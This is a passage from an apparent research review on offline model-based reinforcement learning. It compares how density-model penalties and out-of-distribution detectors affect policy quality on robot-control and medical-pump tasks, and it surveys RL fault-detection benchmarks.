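With MBPO as the base method, no version worked on Hopper or Walker2d, where scores ranged from 2.3 to 14.1. The VAE penalty scored lowest on Hopper with MBPO but tied for highest with MOBILE, so the ranking of the density models can depend on the base method.

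### The medical task

The medical data are the heart-pump records used for CORMPO, and the policies are evaluated on the same kind of simulated patient. All five density models detected the shifted data fairly well, and the neural ODE did best. Among the GORMPO versions, the one with the neural ODE also had the highest reward for stable vital signs and the fewest abrupt changes in pump level. The RealNVP version scored best on lowering the pump level when the patient was stable, which is the purpose of the treatment.

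The VAE and diffusion penalties stayed at zero over 200,000 training steps, so these two versions were effectively plain MBPO, even though both models had done well on the shifted test data. Either the rollouts stayed in familiar states and the other models penalized them needlessly, or the VAE and diffusion models missed unfamiliar rollouts that did not look like data with added noise. The second explanation fits the poorer vital signs that these two versions produced. Under either explanation, the detection test did not predict what the detector would do in training.

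### Pessimism as an explanation

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally gives better policies, but that a very pessimistic density model can give a better policy when the dynamics are uncertain. By their count, the best detector gave the best policy on three of the four datasets, all but Hopper. Picking one of five models at random for each dataset would do at least this well less than 3% of the time. However, they judge detection by several measures and, in the medical task, judge the policy by three, which leaves room to choose measures for which the best detector also has the best policy.

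Their explanation for Hopper is that its episodes end when the robot falls, and the dynamics model predicts badly at those times. The diffusion model's likelihoods there are so low that nearly every predicted step gets the full penalty meant to keep the policy close to the data.

A constant penalty cannot directly steer the policy towards familiar states, because it subtracts the same amount from every predicted reward. It could still work indirectly, because the logged transitions keep their full reward and so are favoured over the predicted ones. In Hopper, the penalty also reduces the reward for each further step the robot stays upright, so it is not obvious why it would teach the robot not to fall.

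Two other results count against the explanation that pessimism helps whenever falls are hard to predict. If that were true, pessimism should have helped on both Hopper and Walker2d, where episodes end with a fall. The neural ODE was also pessimistic, flagging half of the familiar data, and it did well on Hopper, but its score collapsed on Walker2d. On D4RL's ordinary medium datasets, the diffusion penalty lowered MOBILE's Hopper score from 107.0 to 93.6, while the VAE and RealNVP lowered it only to 104.0 and 103.0. On Walker2d's medium data, the diffusion penalty gave the highest score, 91.1 against 87.7 for MOBILE alone.

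The tuning adds another source of doubt, because each result depends on both the density model and the penalty strength, λ, chosen for it. For each density model and dataset, the researchers tried six settings and chose λ from 100 episodes in the simulator, using one training run. With MOBILE on Hopper, for example, they used λ = 0.5 for the diffusion model and 0.8 for RealNVP. They gave the competing methods the same budget and found that returns changed little with λ, though only over two runs.

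### Studies that measure both

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six penalties based on ensembles of dynamics models. They first used logged data from other policies to test whether each penalty was high where the model's prediction was wrong. They then repeated the test on rollouts from policies that had learned to exploit the model's errors, replaying the rollouts in the real simulator as Qiao and colleagues later did for SUMO.

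On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error fell from 0.82 on other policies' data to 0.61 on the exploiting rollouts. On Hopper, it was 0.79 in both tests. A detector can therefore look considerably better on a convenient test set than on the states that come up in training, and the size of the gap depends on the robot.

The clearest evidence that ranking states well doesn't guarantee a good policy comes from two of the six penalties, the ensemble's standard deviation and its variance. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the two order states almost identically. Both had an ROC AUC of 0.90 at picking out the largest 10% of prediction errors. But squaring increases the ratio of large penalties to small ones. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the variance gave significant gains on HalfCheetah but never led to a high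 score on Hopper.

Settings unrelated to detection mattered even more. The researchers searched for the best penalty, penalty strength, rollout length and number of models on each of 12 datasets. This raised the average score from 34.2 in their own run of MOPO to 65.2. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8. The best settings there included MOPO's original penalty, even though it tracked the true error slightly less well than the ensemble's standard deviation. They also included rollouts of 43 steps, whereas MOPO used at most five.

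Lu and colleagues also found that the penalties were better at detecting wrong predictions than at detecting distance from the data. The standard deviation detected the most distant 10% of state-action pairs with a ROC AUC of 0.79. Some predictions far from the data were accurate, and the researchers suggest that rollouts containing them may be why model-based methods succeed, since they teach the policy about situations missing from the log. If so, a perfect familiarity score could produce a worse policy than a less accurate score would, because it would penalize useful rollouts along with harmful ones.

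In *Beyond Penalization*, better detection of unfamiliar actions also came with almost no gain in average score. The paper finds that a diffusion model is clearly better than a VAE at identifying these actions. But when its diffusion-based method penalized every unfamiliar action, it averaged 91.6, compared with 91.4 for SVR, which applies such a penalty using a VAE. The two methods differ in other ways, and the similar averages combine a gain on HalfCheetah with a loss on Walker2d.

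The threshold that gave the best policy was sometimes a poor one for detection. On the medium-expert data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, the full method worked best when it treated the 20% of logged actions with the highest errors as unfamiliar, which by the usual standard is a false alarm rate of 20%. On the more varied medium and medium-replay data, the researchers used 1%. They attribute the difference to how narrow the data are. This is another possible explanation for the success of pessimistic models on GORMPO's thinned datasets, which were all medium-expert, though it doesn't explain why the results for Hopper and Walker2d differed so much.

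SUMO is the main example of better detection accompanied by better policies. It tracked errors in rollouts more closely than ensembles did, and it raised average returns. But replacing the ensemble score changed the size of the penalty as well as its accuracy, so better detection may not account for all of the improvement.

### Benchmarks for reinforcement learning agents

Several benchmarks measure detection alone, using an agent that has finished training. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changes the physics of simple environments or corrupts the images that the agent receives. Ensembles detected these changes best among three uncertainty methods. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis and Franzmeyer, 2024) adds disturbances that are correlated over time, because real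 faults seldom affect each time step independently. The paper's detector, DEXTER, looks for unusual patterns in the time series and did better than existing detectors.

Detection results depend heavily on how a benchmark creates its unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues created some faults by altering recordings of a simulated lunar lander and applied others while the lander was flying. For each of six faults, the table gives the highest ROC AUC among their eight detectors and how many steps that detector took to raise an alarm. The count stops at 334 steps, when the episode ends.

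| Fault | How applied | Best ROC AUC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all sensors | altered recording | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings up to ten steps old | altered recording | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine stuck on one command | in flight | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements too large | in flight | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually growing too large | in flight | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | in flight | 0.636 | 334 |

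Added noise is almost perfectly detectable because it breaks the relations between sensors at every step. A delayed reading is a state the lander was in earlier, so a density or distance score for single states can't detect the delay. Faults in flight also tend to produce physically plausible states, at least at first. Model rollouts probably resemble these harder cases more than noise, since a network trained on real transitions usually predicts states whose coordinates are consistent with each other.

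GORMPO's test data may be even easier, because the shift moves every joint angle, speed and motor command in the same direction. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that relies on similarly simple cues, using only the average over an episode and a kernel similarity to a summary of the training data. On standard benchmarks, it matched or beat far more complex detectors, with accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong baselines and about 1/600 of the computation. Either most faults leave simple traces, as the researchers suggest, or the benchmarks include too few faults that don't.

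The delays in the table show, as GORMPO found with the kernel estimate, that good ranking does not ensure a useful threshold. In most of the slow cases, the best-ranking detector compared each new state with a dynamics model's predictions. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights, so it often ranked faulty steps correctly without ever raising an alarm. On the fault that makes all movements too large, a detector based on statistics of recent time steps had a slightly lower ROC AUC (0.899) than the best-ranking detector but raised its alarm after 27 steps instead of 297.

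The alarms in Mittag and colleagues' tests never change what the lander does next, so the results can't show whether earlier or more accurate alarms would prevent crashes. Preventing a crash also depends on whether the lander still has a safe action left when the alarm comes. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that alarms alone cannot guarantee safety, and that researchers may tune new detectors to the public set of faults. It recommends testing on whole families of faults that the designers have not seen.
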